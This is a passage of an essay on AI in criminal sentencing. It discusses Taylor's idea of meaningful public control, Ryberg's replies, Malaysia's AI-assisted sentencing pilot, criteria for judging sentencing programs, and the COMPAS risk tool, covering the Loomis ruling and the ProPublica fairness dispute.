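To find that other person, Taylor draws on the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without direct human input. Many participants demand "meaningful human control" over these weapons, though they haven't agreed on what it means. A veto isn't enough, because a commander may lack the time, knowledge or confidence to use it. Taylor considers control meaningful when it makes the person who has it morally responsible for the result. Joe has a veto but has given up using it.

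The first principle that Taylor considers, meaningful judicial control, allows a judge to consult a program and often agree with it, but for each sentence she has to understand why the program made its recommendation and decide for herself that it is right. Taylor doubts that courts could achieve this. A program as good as Judy might be too complex for most judges to understand, and a company might keep its workings secret, as the maker of the risk tool COMPAS does. Even judges who understood the program and were free to ignore it could come to trust it too much. He also thinks the principle is too narrow, because the person who takes responsibility for a sentence doesn't have to be a judge.

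People can control an autonomous weapon through its design as well as its use, and the same may be true of a sentencing program. If programmers write ProTRACTOR so that it predictably gives longer sentences for racing, they have implicitly condemned people who race. This would satisfy a second principle, meaningful human control, whoever the programmers were. Taylor rejects that principle because it matters who is condemning. A software company's condemnation of Courtney's driving wouldn't show his victim that the community took her rights seriously. A judge's condemnation can show her this because a judge has standing, the position that entitles someone to condemn on the community's behalf.

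Taylor therefore settles on meaningful public control, which requires "public agents" to have meaningful control over sentencing decisions. Public agents are people who act for the political community. Judges are the familiar example, but officials who design a sentencing program at a public agency could also qualify. In theory, every citizen could tell the offender in court what they thought of his crime, but public agents do this on their behalf.

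Under these principles, ProTRACTOR's origin matters a great deal, but the original story leaves it out. The table applies the principles to different versions of ProTRACTOR, all of which produce equally good sentences.

| How the court chooses its sentences | Judicial control | Human control | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judy decides for herself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joe follows rules that a public agency wrote into the program | No | Yes | Yes |
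| Joe follows rules that a private firm wrote as it saw fit | No | Yes | No |
| Joe follows a program that learned from past sentences and that nobody can explain | No | No | No |

Ryberg asks why Joe should lose his standing as a public agent by following an algorithm. He still holds the office, and if his sentences match Judy's, they reflect the public's values just as well as hers do. This is true, but Joe doesn't use his standing to decide how grave a crime was. Similarly, an ambassador who reads out whatever a stranger hands her is still the ambassador, and her words may bind her government, but nobody in the government has considered them.

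Ryberg's examples of fixed fines and three-strikes laws don't count against public control, because legislatures made both. Nor does public control rule out every judge who behaves like Joe. In the second row of the table, Joe announces a grade of condemnation that public officials decided on, much as a judge does when she imposes the mandatory life sentence for murder. Taylor accepts this, since he says that sentencing can keep its expressive function even when judges defer to algorithms. His principle is stricter than the premise considered in the last case, that some moral agent must have made the value judgment, because it also requires that agent to be entitled to speak for the community.

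*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) reaches a similar view about public administration in general. Machines may support officials but have no moral status of their own, and democratic legitimacy depends on all the human moral agents in the bureaucracy being answerable to elected officials. Taylor asks for somewhat more, because a minister might answer to Parliament for buying ProTRACTOR without knowing or caring how it ranks burglary against dangerous driving.

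### What public control asks of a program's makers

Machine learning makes public control difficult even when a government agency builds the program, because the program infers its weights and nobody decides on them. Taylor thinks holding anyone responsible for the program's recommendations may require techniques that show people how it works.

Explaining a program doesn't seem to be enough to give public agents control over it. Suppose the agency discovers that its program adds four months to a sentence when the offender is unemployed. It now understands the program better, but it hasn't decided that unemployed offenders deserve more condemnation, and it would probably be horrified by the idea. Public agents gain control only when they can remove the four months or choose to keep them.

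For Taylor, effective control by the political community makes someone a public agent, so a private company's engineers can qualify if democratic bodies control what they build. This seems to require contracts that specify the program strictly. Taylor wonders why a government that could write such a specification wouldn't build the program itself. One possible answer is that legislators may know how many months they want to add for racing without knowing how to write reliable software. The contract should then let the engineers choose the database but not the number of months. Taylor thinks a government that can't limit a company's discretion in this way may have to do the work itself.

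Taylor considers a looser basis for responsibility, drawing on the political philosopher David Miller's argument that members of a like-minded group can share responsibility for what other members do. By analogy, citizens might be responsible for a program's sentences if the sentences reflected their widely held convictions. Taylor isn't satisfied, because Miller's kind of responsibility concerns who should bear the gains and losses from an outcome. Taxpayers might owe compensation to a man whom the program kept in prison too long, even though the decision to keep him there wasn't theirs. Agreement can also be a coincidence. A company might happen to hate burglary as much as the public does, just as the neighbour with the cellar happened to agree with the court about Courtney.

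Taylor's account of public agents has the same difficulty, because he describes them as following the community's preferences or values. Ryberg points out that judges often impose sentences that don't match public preferences, and that it would be absurd to say they lose their standing by doing so. Taylor mentions another account that handles this better, on which representatives act in the public's name when they stay within their mandate. On that account, an agency with a mandate from the legislature could write rules for ProTRACTOR that were more lenient towards burglars than most voters would like, and still condemn burglars on the voters' behalf. Voters could press the legislature to change the mandate.

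### How much condemnation is worth

Taylor argues that something valuable is lost without public control, but Ryberg notes that he doesn't discuss how valuable it is. This omission is easy to miss in the story of the two judges. Their sentences are equally good, so even a slight loss of condemnation gives us a reason to prefer Judy. But a real government might have to choose between a judge who condemns properly and a program that treats similar offenders more consistently, costs less and cuts the wait for a hearing from a year to a month. People waiting in jail to be sentenced might gladly accept slightly less meaningful condemnation in exchange for an earlier hearing.

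Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated systems can promote freedom and equality by removing the need for human discretion in government, since discretion lets some people dominate others. On this view, Joe's refusal to use his own judgment may count in his favour. But if a private firm wrote ProTRACTOR's rules as it saw fit, the firm now has the discretion that Joe gave up, and defendants can't see how the firm uses it. People who worry about domination therefore have their own reason to want public control over the rules.

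Taylor also cites Tommie Shelby, who argues that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may lack the standing to condemn. Shelby suggests that the American authorities should use punishment only to contain violent crime, without claiming the moral high ground. A program that condemned nobody might suit such a state. Taylor would still want public agents in charge, because the contradictions of an unjust system are easier to see when officials have to make the hard decisions themselves.

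The exchange seems to have stopped there. Taylor's publication list at Stockholm University includes a 2025 article on whether AI systems can act in our name, but nothing presented as a reply to Ryberg. Ryberg's later *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* focuses on how well judges and algorithms determine sentences, the question Taylor sets aside in the story.

### A court without Joe

Suppose the court dismisses Joe. ProTRACTOR's sentence appears on a screen and prison staff carry it out, which is the third degree of delegation. The sentences stay the same, since Joe never changed one. But several of Ryberg's replies depended on Joe's presence. He held a public office, knew what the offender had done, was capable of indignation, and told the offender in person that it was wrong. A screen can display the same words, but it is less clear that anyone has addressed them to the offender.

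Löhr identifies a problem of this kind in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Statements, promises and orders always create commitments and entitlements between people, so when a chatbot produces them, there can be no speaker who is responsible for them. If condemnation works the same way, someone who is told that he did a serious wrong is entitled to ask his accuser to defend the claim. An offender could at least ask Joe to do this, even if Joe's answer was poor.

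Public agents might still condemn offenders from a distance. Someone who puts up a notice reading "Anyone who parks here is selfish" condemns drivers they have never met. A public agency could condemn Courtney in a similar way, by deciding in advance how many years a driver deserves for racing and injuring someone, then letting the machine apply the decision. The agency would also have to appoint an official to defend the rule when an offender challenged it.

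But a notice condemns people only for what its author had in mind. Suppose a driver joins a street race because his drunk younger brother is in another car and he hopes to make him pull over. If the agency never considered such a motive, ProTRACTOR would still produce a number, and we are assuming it would be a good one, but no public agent would have decided how wrong this man's driving was. A court without Joe would have to send unusual cases to a human judge, and somebody would have to make sure the machine could recognise them.

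It also matters whether the machine only sentences people or convicts them too. If a jury has found a driver guilty, people have already condemned what he did, and the machine decides only how severe his sentence is. The court in *Mercy* has no jury. Its designers may have condemned murder in general, but if Raven had run out of time, he would have died without any person concluding that he killed his wife.

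Public control also limits what a machine may delegate to other machines. If ProTRACTOR uses a second program to estimate a car's speed from video, that program only needs to be accurate, because it supplies a fact. If it uses a second program to decide how much remorse should count, the public agents need control over that program as well. Taylor's conditions for private contractors apply here too, so whoever delegates the work must first settle the value judgments in it. A machine that could choose its own helpers, and replace one whenever it found a better performer, would break this condition unless officials had approved the weight that every possible helper would give to factors such as remorse. This would be true even if the resulting sentences were equally good, because after enough replacements nobody could tell an offender whose judgment of his crime had determined his sentence.

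## When two sentencing methods disagree

Taylor stipulates that ProTRACTOR sentences offenders as well as a good judge does. But when a real program and a judge choose different sentences, someone has to work out which sentence is better.

On 19 February 2020, a magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, became the first in Malaysia to pass sentence with the help of AI, according to Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020). In one early case, the court convicted Denis P. Modili of possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The program recommended ten months in prison, but the magistrate gave him twelve, to send "a clear message" to offenders and would-be offenders. The High Court later shortened the sentence without explaining why, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026).

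The disagreement was over how long Modili's sentence should be, not over what he had in his possession. To judge whether the program is any good, a court needs a way to determine whether ten months was a better sentence than twelve.

### How the Malaysian program arrives at a sentence

Sarawak Information Systems, a state government firm, built the program from sentences that courts in Sabah and Sarawak passed between 2014 and 2019. At first it covered only rape and drug possession. Courts in Kuala Lumpur began using it for 20 types of crime in mid-2021, according to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022). Judges there enter the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs. The program then suggests a sentencing range based on similar cases in Sabah and Sarawak.

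The firm removed race from the variables to reduce bias, though nationality and occupation may partly stand in for it. Marital status raises a different problem. Past judges may have sentenced married men more leniently because prison would leave a family without an income, or because they found married men more respectable. A program that learns from those sentences would learn the same leniency whatever the reason for it.

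Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, use details from the judgment on Modili to guess how the program works. They discuss two standard techniques. Linear regression weights each factor and adds the results to predict a quantity, such as a number of months. Logistic regression predicts how likely a case is to fall into a category, such as prison rather than a fine.

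The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes another drug case, in which the magistrate clicked a button and read out a recommendation of nine months, based on an estimated probability of 52.56%. The magistrate asked the accused whether he still pleaded guilty, invited both sides to comment on the recommendation, and then imposed the nine months. If the program uses something like logistic regression, the percentage probably describes how often courts have chosen that kind of sentence in comparable cases, not the chance that the man deserved nine months.

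Judges in the two states followed the program in only a third of the cases analysed by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think-tank. Some gave lighter sentences than it suggested because of mitigating factors, and others gave heavier ones because they thought the suggested sentence wouldn't deter people. These judges were not behaving like Judge Joe. But Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer who considered his client's sentence too harsh, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that young magistrates may accept the program's view without question because it "acts like a senior judge".

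In later cases, too, magistrates sometimes departed from the program's recommendation and sometimes followed it. In 2021 a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur fined a man 1,800 ringgit for hurting someone, when the program had suggested 800 to 1,000. In 2025 a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine appealed against a ten-month sentence that the program had recommended and a magistrate had imposed. He had seven times as much as Modili, for whom the program had recommended the same term, though the men may have differed in other ways. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the High Court dismissed his complaint because the magistrate had applied the correct principles and considered everything relevant. Courts normally decide appeals this way, but the ruling does not settle whether ten months was a better sentence than eight.

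### Inconsistent judges

David Wong, then the most senior judge in Sabah and Sarawak, gave the main argument for the program when he assured the public that it "will lead to consistency of sentencing" (SoyaCincau, 2020). He said that people everywhere complain when one offender gets a year in prison and another gets only a fine, and that a machine analysing all the data would fix this.

The best-known evidence of human inconsistency is the parole study that Taylor mentions, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). It examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, prisoners got a favourable ruling about 65% of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end, then jumped back to about 65% after the judges had eaten.

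Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that the cases didn't come up in random order. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each group the prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. This order could therefore produce a decline even if the judges were never hungry. Those averages alone, though, suggest a fall of about 20 percentage points, much smaller than the one in the study. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers.

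In 2016 the psychologist Andreas Glöckner suggested another possible reason for the rise in refusals before breaks. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. He simulated this and concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of breaks. The study is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a prisoner's freedom depends on when the judge last ate.

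Researchers have repeatedly found that judges in the same jurisdiction sentence similar offenders differently, and that courts in the United States and elsewhere treat black and brown people more harshly. A judge can also be consistent but sentence differently from other judges. In an interview for *The challenges of being imperfect*, a judge with 23 years of experience said that higher courts had changed most of the judge's decisions in the area under discussion, usually by increasing the sentence. The judge thought those courts had reduced a sentence fewer than ten times. A tool that showed what other judges do might have helped, and several interviewees complained that they had no such data.

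But consistency can't be the whole aim. A parole board that refused everyone would be perfectly consistent, and so was Malaysia's mandatory death penalty, which the country abolished in 2023. In a speech reported in Malaysiakini's *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用* (2026), Malaysia's Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid, cited that reform as an example of why judicial discretion matters, because judges can now consider the circumstances of each case. He also said that technology may speed up the courts but must never decide what is just.

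Even if Danziger and colleagues were right that meal breaks affected the rulings, we couldn't tell from their figures whether the judges were too strict before lunch or too generous after it. For that, we would need to know which prisoners should have been released.

### What would make one method better?

In "Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence" (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024), Jesper Ryberg supposes that engineers have dealt with the usual worries about bias, secrecy and cost, and that a court must choose between two sentencing programs that both seem to do a good job. The court should pick the better one, but Ryberg argues that no available criterion for "better" is both ethically acceptable and usable.

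The simplest criterion is to prefer whichever program comes closer to the sentences human judges would have given. Ryberg calls this indistinguishability, and it suits a program like Malaysia's, which learns from past sentences. He rejects it because judges make mistakes. If a biased judge would give someone eight months and an unbiased one would give six, we want the program to give six. Hospitals want software that finds the tumours radiologists miss, and courts should likewise want programs that avoid judges' mistakes.

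The criterion doesn't give a clear answer in Modili's case. Twelve months is correct by definition if the standard is what his own magistrate would do, but ten may be closer to correct if the standard is what most magistrates would do.

A better criterion is to prefer the program whose sentences fit the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg considers this almost a truism, but a court couldn't apply it. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, more so now than a few decades ago, when retributivism dominated. Even if a court settled on one theory, the theory wouldn't specify an exact sentence.

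A utilitarian would need to know how each possible sentence affects everyone, and there is often too little evidence to tell the effects of six months from those of seven. Retributivists have said much more about how crimes should rank against one another than about how much punishment each deserves. Their principle of ordinal proportionality requires a worse crime to receive a harsher punishment. Sentences of 3, 6 and 12 months for three increasingly serious crimes satisfy it, but so do sentences of 3, 6 and 12 years. A few retributivists have tried to set the actual levels of punishment, but Ryberg finds that they offer only general frameworks, which other theorists have heavily criticised.

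The remaining criterion, which Ryberg calls the over-punishment criterion, is meant to work without exact numbers. Many theorists who agree on little else think courts punish too much. Consequentialists point to research suggesting that long prison terms prevent little crime, and the retributivist Andreas von Hirsch has argued that even the most serious crimes should seldom bring more than five years in prison. If these theorists are right, a court could prefer whichever program is more lenient.

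On this criterion, the program did better than both the magistrate in Modili's case and the one who imposed the larger fine. But other Malaysian judges gave lighter sentences than it recommended, so the criterion can't tell us whether the program did better across the whole pilot. Ryberg illustrates the difficulty with two programs and three offenders. One program recommends 3, 6 and 8 months, and the other recommends 4, 3 and 9. The second is one month harsher to two of the offenders but three months more lenient to another. If all six sentences are too long, a retributivist has to decide whether three extra months for one person are worse than one extra month each for two others, and Ryberg knows of no retributivist who has explained how to do this.

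The criterion would work well if one program followed von Hirsch and the other followed current practice. But Ryberg doubts that governments would ever consider a program as radical as the first, so the choice will usually be between programs that differ only slightly. The criterion also can't be applied without limit, because it would favor a program that released every murderer over any harsher one. To know when sentences had fallen far enough, we would need the numbers that the criterion was meant to do without.

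If past sentences are not the standard, Ryberg sees no point in developers training a program to reproduce them. But he thinks politicians would be unlikely to accept a program trained on ideal sentences, because it would depart too far from current practice. Frej Thomsen, whose work Ryberg discusses, favours fully automated sentencing but thinks people should write the rules by hand, partly because a program trained on unjust sentences would only repeat the injustice more efficiently.

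This criticism of past sentences may be too strong. Suppose judges rank crimes sensibly but punish all of them too much. A legislature could train a program on their decisions and then cut every recommendation by a third, which would shorten sentences without changing the ranking. The cut wouldn't help where the ranking is unfair, for example because judges treat crack cocaine as much worse than powder for no good reason. Somebody would also have to decide how much to cut.

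### Averaging the experts

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas answered Ryberg in the same journal with a way to proceed despite the disagreement. He would ask experts with different views on punishment what the best sentence would be in each of a range of cases, then take the mean or median of their answers as the target. Under his Expert Agreement Criterion, the better program is the one whose recommendations are closer to the targets overall. The criterion is meant to be very likely to identify the better program, not to define what makes a sentence right.

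The criterion considers a whole range of cases, so it can compare programs that are each harsher in some cases and milder in others. Ryberg counts this as a major advantage over the over-punishment criterion, but he makes three objections in his reply, *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms* (2024).

Experts disagree about the type of punishment as well as the amount. If one recommends two years in prison and another recommends community service, there is no obvious average. Douglas might ask the experts how many hours of service are as severe as a month in prison. But treating community service as a short prison sentence would misrepresent the view of an expert who thinks prison is wrong for this crime.

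Ryberg also doubts that an average brings us closer to the truth. If a consequentialist thinks one year is right and a retributivist thinks three, the average is two years, which both consider wrong. This objection seems weaker, because a court that doesn't know which expert is right can sensibly choose a sentence that both reject. Suppose each expert is equally likely to be right. A court that chooses two years will be off by one year, while a court that chooses one year will be either exactly right or off by two. The average error is the same, so the compromise gains nothing if every month of error matters equally. It is the better choice if two undeserved years are more than twice as bad as one, as many people would think.

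His most serious objection is that many of the experts have no number to give. A retributivist who knows only that burglary is worse than theft can't honestly answer "fourteen months". She might still give a number if a researcher asked for one, but the average would then include a guess that doesn't follow from her theory.

### A ranking that depends on the theory

An invented example shows how much depends on the theory of punishment, even when everyone can give exact numbers. Two methods sentence the same three offenders, and two theories disagree about what the offenders deserve. Sentences are in months.

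| | Theft | Burglary | Assault | Total error if the stricter theory is right | Total error if the milder theory is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12 | 24 | 36 | 10 | 14 |
| Method B | 10 | 30 | 36 | 6 | 18 |
| Right sentence on the stricter theory | 12 | 30 | 40 | | |
| Right sentence on the milder theory | 8 | 20 | 30 | | |

The total error is the sum of how far each sentence is from the right one. On the stricter theory, method A is exactly right for the theft, 6 months too low for the burglary and 4 months too low for the assault, for a total error of 10 months. Method B has a lower total error than A on the stricter theory and a higher one on the milder theory. The over-punishment criterion doesn't rank the two methods, because the thief gets a lighter sentence under B and the burglar gets a lighter one under A.

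Someone who isn't sure which theory is right can weight the errors by their confidence in each theory. If *p* is the probability that the stricter theory is right, the expected error of A is 10*p* + 14(1 − *p*), or 14 − 4*p*. For B it is 6*p* + 18(1 − *p*), or 18 − 12*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half. So someone who is 60% confident in the stricter theory should prefer B, and someone who is 40% confident should prefer A, even though they agree on all the facts of the three cases.

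Douglas's criterion combines the experts' sentences before measuring errors. With one expert from each side, the targets are 10, 25 and 35 months. Method A misses them by a total of 4 months and B by 6, so A ranks higher, whereas the two tie under the method that weights errors by confidence. A does well because its 24 months for burglary is close to 25, the average of the experts' 20 and 30, even though neither expert thinks 24 months is right.

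The difference gets larger if six experts out of ten hold the stricter theory. The mean sentences become 10.4, 26 and 36, and A is still better, by 3.6 to 4.4. But the median sentences are exactly the stricter theory's, so B is better, by 6 to 10. Douglas allows either the mean or the median, and here which method is better depends on that choice.

How errors are counted also depends on a value judgment. So far, a month too many has counted the same as a month too few. If a month too many is twice as bad, A's expected error becomes 28 − 18*p* and B's becomes 36 − 30*p*. B is then better only for someone more than two-thirds confident in the stricter theory.

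Real theories are also much vaguer than these. Suppose we were certain of the stricter theory, but its supporters could say only that the burglary deserves between 24 and 30 months. A has the smaller total error if the right figure is below 28 months, and B does if it is above 28. Even this six-month range, which is modest for penal theory, prevents us from ranking the methods. This is Ryberg's problem of missing numbers, and we can't remove it by averaging experts or weighting theories.

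Some comparisons can still be made. If a method gave 60 months for the theft, both theories would rank it below A and B, and no plausible change in the figures would alter that. Ryberg accepts that a program recommending life sentences for all thefts would be easy to dismiss. His problem arises when two methods are close, as a program and a magistrate usually are.

### Comparing machines with the judges we have

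The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao thinks we should compare machines with what courts do now, rather than with an ideal that no court has achieved. This is appealing because a defendant in Kota Kinabalu will get either the program's sentence or a magistrate's, and an objection that applies equally to both is no reason to prefer either.

*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a Leiden chapter in the same book as Chiao's, objects that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement unless we know what ideal we are aiming for. The chapter accepts that a small improvement on current practice is worth having. But ten months and twelve were both realistic sentences for Modili, and being told to compare them doesn't help us decide which is better.

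The objection is right about his case but too strong as a general rule. Suppose local judges add two months when a defendant is black, and a program gives the same sentences without the extra two months. Retributivists and consequentialists could all prefer the program without agreeing on which sentences are correct. Chiao's comparison works when a program removes a fault that every reasonable theory condemns, but not when it merely moves sentences up or down.

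Poama's *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing* attributes a proposal that falls between the two to Chiao and several others. A program would predict the sentence other judges would typically give in a similar case, and the judge would adjust hers to fit. Suppose two judges would give the same offender 6 and 10 months, and the program brings both to 8. This is fairer, because the offender's sentence no longer depends on which courtroom he is sent to. But if 6 months was right, the average error is still 2 months. Before, one judge was right and the other was 4 months too high, and now both are 2 months too high.

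The proposal also needs judges to keep deciding independently. The program would update its predictions from their decisions, so if every judge waited to see the typical sentence before choosing one, the program would increasingly learn from its own earlier predictions. Sentences would look more consistent even as judges exercised less independent judgment.

The Leiden chapter favors comparing humans and machines by how well each can make a legitimate sentencing decision. That is worth asking, but it is a separate question from whether a sentence is the right length, since a court with legitimate authority to sentence Modili could still have given him too many months.

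Even when we can't tell which of two sentences is better, we may still be able to assess the reasons for them. Modili's magistrate added two months to deter other people. Ryberg quotes the criminologist Michael Tonry, who reviewed the research and found little or no reason to believe that harsher punishments deter more than milder ones. A defence lawyer could have put this to the High Court without knowing what sentence Modili deserved. This argument wouldn't have shown that ten months was right. She also couldn't have challenged the program in the same way, because it recommended ten months without giving a purpose for any of them.

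## Risk scores in real cases: COMPAS and RisCanvi

Unlike the Malaysian program's recommendations, a risk score has the clear purpose of estimating how likely someone is to offend again. What people do after release partly tests that estimate, but the history of two long-running tools, COMPAS and RisCanvi, suggests that risk scores are easier to assess than sentences only in some respects. Some American judges see COMPAS scores before they pass sentence, and prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi when they consider leave and parole.

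### Eric Loomis's scores

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report on him with COMPAS scores attached.

According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff place, supervise and treat offenders. The program uses information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Most of this information concerns his criminal record, but it also covers a few things that can change, such as drug use and criminal friends. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers, which showed that he had been arrested 12 times before and returned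 to custody at least five times while on parole. The program scores the defendant from one to ten on each of three risks: misconduct before trial, any reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools", and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

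Loomis argued that using the scores had denied him due process. His first objection was that Northpointe treats the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, could correct the answers in it and could argue that the scores were wrong. That helps a defendant whose file lists too many arrests, but not one whose arrests are weighted too heavily, because he can't see the weights. Blythe, in Mosley's story, was in a similar position.

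He also objected that COMPAS compares people with groups, while he had a right to an individual sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS works this way. Wisconsin warns in its own guidance that a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. The court still allowed the scores as one factor among several. This seems partly reasonable, because a judge who expects trouble from a man with 12 arrests is also generalising from other people. But unlike the program, she can listen to what makes this man different.

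Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS takes sex into account. The court answered that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would give inaccurate scores for both. It also said Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex.

### What the court allowed

The court let judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. It forbade them to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe his sentence should be, and called risk assessment "a poor fit" for setting a sentence's length. The scores also can't be the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe. Judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently, and any report with COMPAS scores must carry five warnings:

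- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies question whether COMPAS labels too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet checked it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
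- Northpointe developed it for prison authorities, not for sentencing.

These rules are hard to follow together. If two men are both heading for prison and the judge diverts one of them because his score is low, the score has helped decide which of them goes to prison, and the court said it may not do that. Loomis's judge cited the scores when he ruled out probation, which left only prison.

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court upheld the sentence partly because the sentencing judge said afterwards that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may have been right, but people are poor at identifying what influenced them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

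Another Wisconsin judge did change a sentence because of the scores. *Does predictive sentencing make sense?* (Castro, Rubel and Schwartz, 2024) describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The lawyers on both sides agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge said Zilly's risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, and said he would probably have given 18 months originally if he hadn't seen the COMPAS scores.

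### Error rates in Broward County

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, ProPublica published an investigation called *Machine Bias*. Its reporters took the COMPAS scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who had faced new charges within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
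|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at nearly twice the rate it did white defendants. It was also much more likely to give a low risk score to white defendants who went on to reoffend than to black defendants who did.

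Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Among defendants whom COMPAS labelled higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. A judge could therefore draw roughly the same conclusion from the label whatever the defendant's race, which is what Northpointe thought fairness required.

Both sides had their sums right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed why a tool could pass one test and fail the other. She used an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

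FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols mean:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people labelled high risk among those who don't reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share who reoffend among those labelled high risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people not labelled high risk among those who do reoffend.

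The identity follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 where half reoffend, a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 flags 65% of the 500 reoffenders, or 325 people. Since six in every ten people it flags reoffend, it also wrongly flags about 217 of the 500 who don't, a false positive rate of about 43%. In a second group of 1,000, where only 300 reoffend, the same tool flags 195 of them and wrongly flags 130 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 19%.

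People who get the label reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the label if he belongs to the first group. Broward County fits this pattern. About 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended by ProPublica's measure, and putting those figures into the formula gives false positive rates within about a percentage point of ProPublica's.

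Better programming alone cannot remove the difference unless the base rates become equal or the predictions become perfect, so a designer can only choose where it appears. The table shows three choices for the same two groups, with the first group's figure listed first.

| What the designer keeps equal | False positive rate | Reoffend among those labelled high risk | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
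| Meaning of the label, and share missed | 43% and 19% | 60% and 60% | 35% and 35% |
| False positive rate, and share missed | 30% and 30% | 68% and 48% | 35% and 35% |
| False positive rate, and meaning of the label | 19% and 19% | 60% and 60% | 72% and 35% |

In the second row, a judge who treats everyone with the label alike will be too harsh on the second group, because its labelled members are less dangerous. In the third row, the tool misses most of the reoffenders in the first group, whose victims may well live in the same neighbourhoods. Someone must choose which equality to give up, and that choice is a value judgment about who should suffer from the tool's mistakes. A judge who sees only a bar chart cannot know who made that choice.

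Whoever builds a risk tool also decides whether arrests are a good enough substitute for crimes, and the base rate can hide that decision. ProPublica's records, like most, show arrests and charges, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a tool can predict arrests accurately while exaggerating the difference in behaviour.

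### Strangers on the internet, and what came later

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS against people with no training. They recruited participants online, gave each of them short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, and asked who would reoffend within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, the average participant about 62%, and the majority answer of 20 participants 67%. A simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

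This is a stronger argument against secret formulas than against software. If two facts that any court can look up predict as well as a trade secret, a court loses little accuracy by insisting on a formula that defendants can read. The result doesn't show that judges would match COMPAS, because the researchers told participants after each answer whether they had been right, and judges seldom find out what happened to the people they released. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and got similar results, but people did worse than the algorithm when they didn't get this feedback.

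Risk scores remained in use in American justice after the controversy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. The First Step Act of 2018 required federal prisons to assess every inmate's risk of reoffending, and made the result relevant to early transfer out of prison. But in 2020 California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. Northpointe's tools now belong to a company called equivant, and courts still used COMPAS for bail and sentencing in 2024, according to Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*. The Broward figures describe one county's defendants more than a decade ago, so they don't show how a current tool performs, but Chouldechova's arithmetic applies to all of these tools.

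### How RisCanvi works

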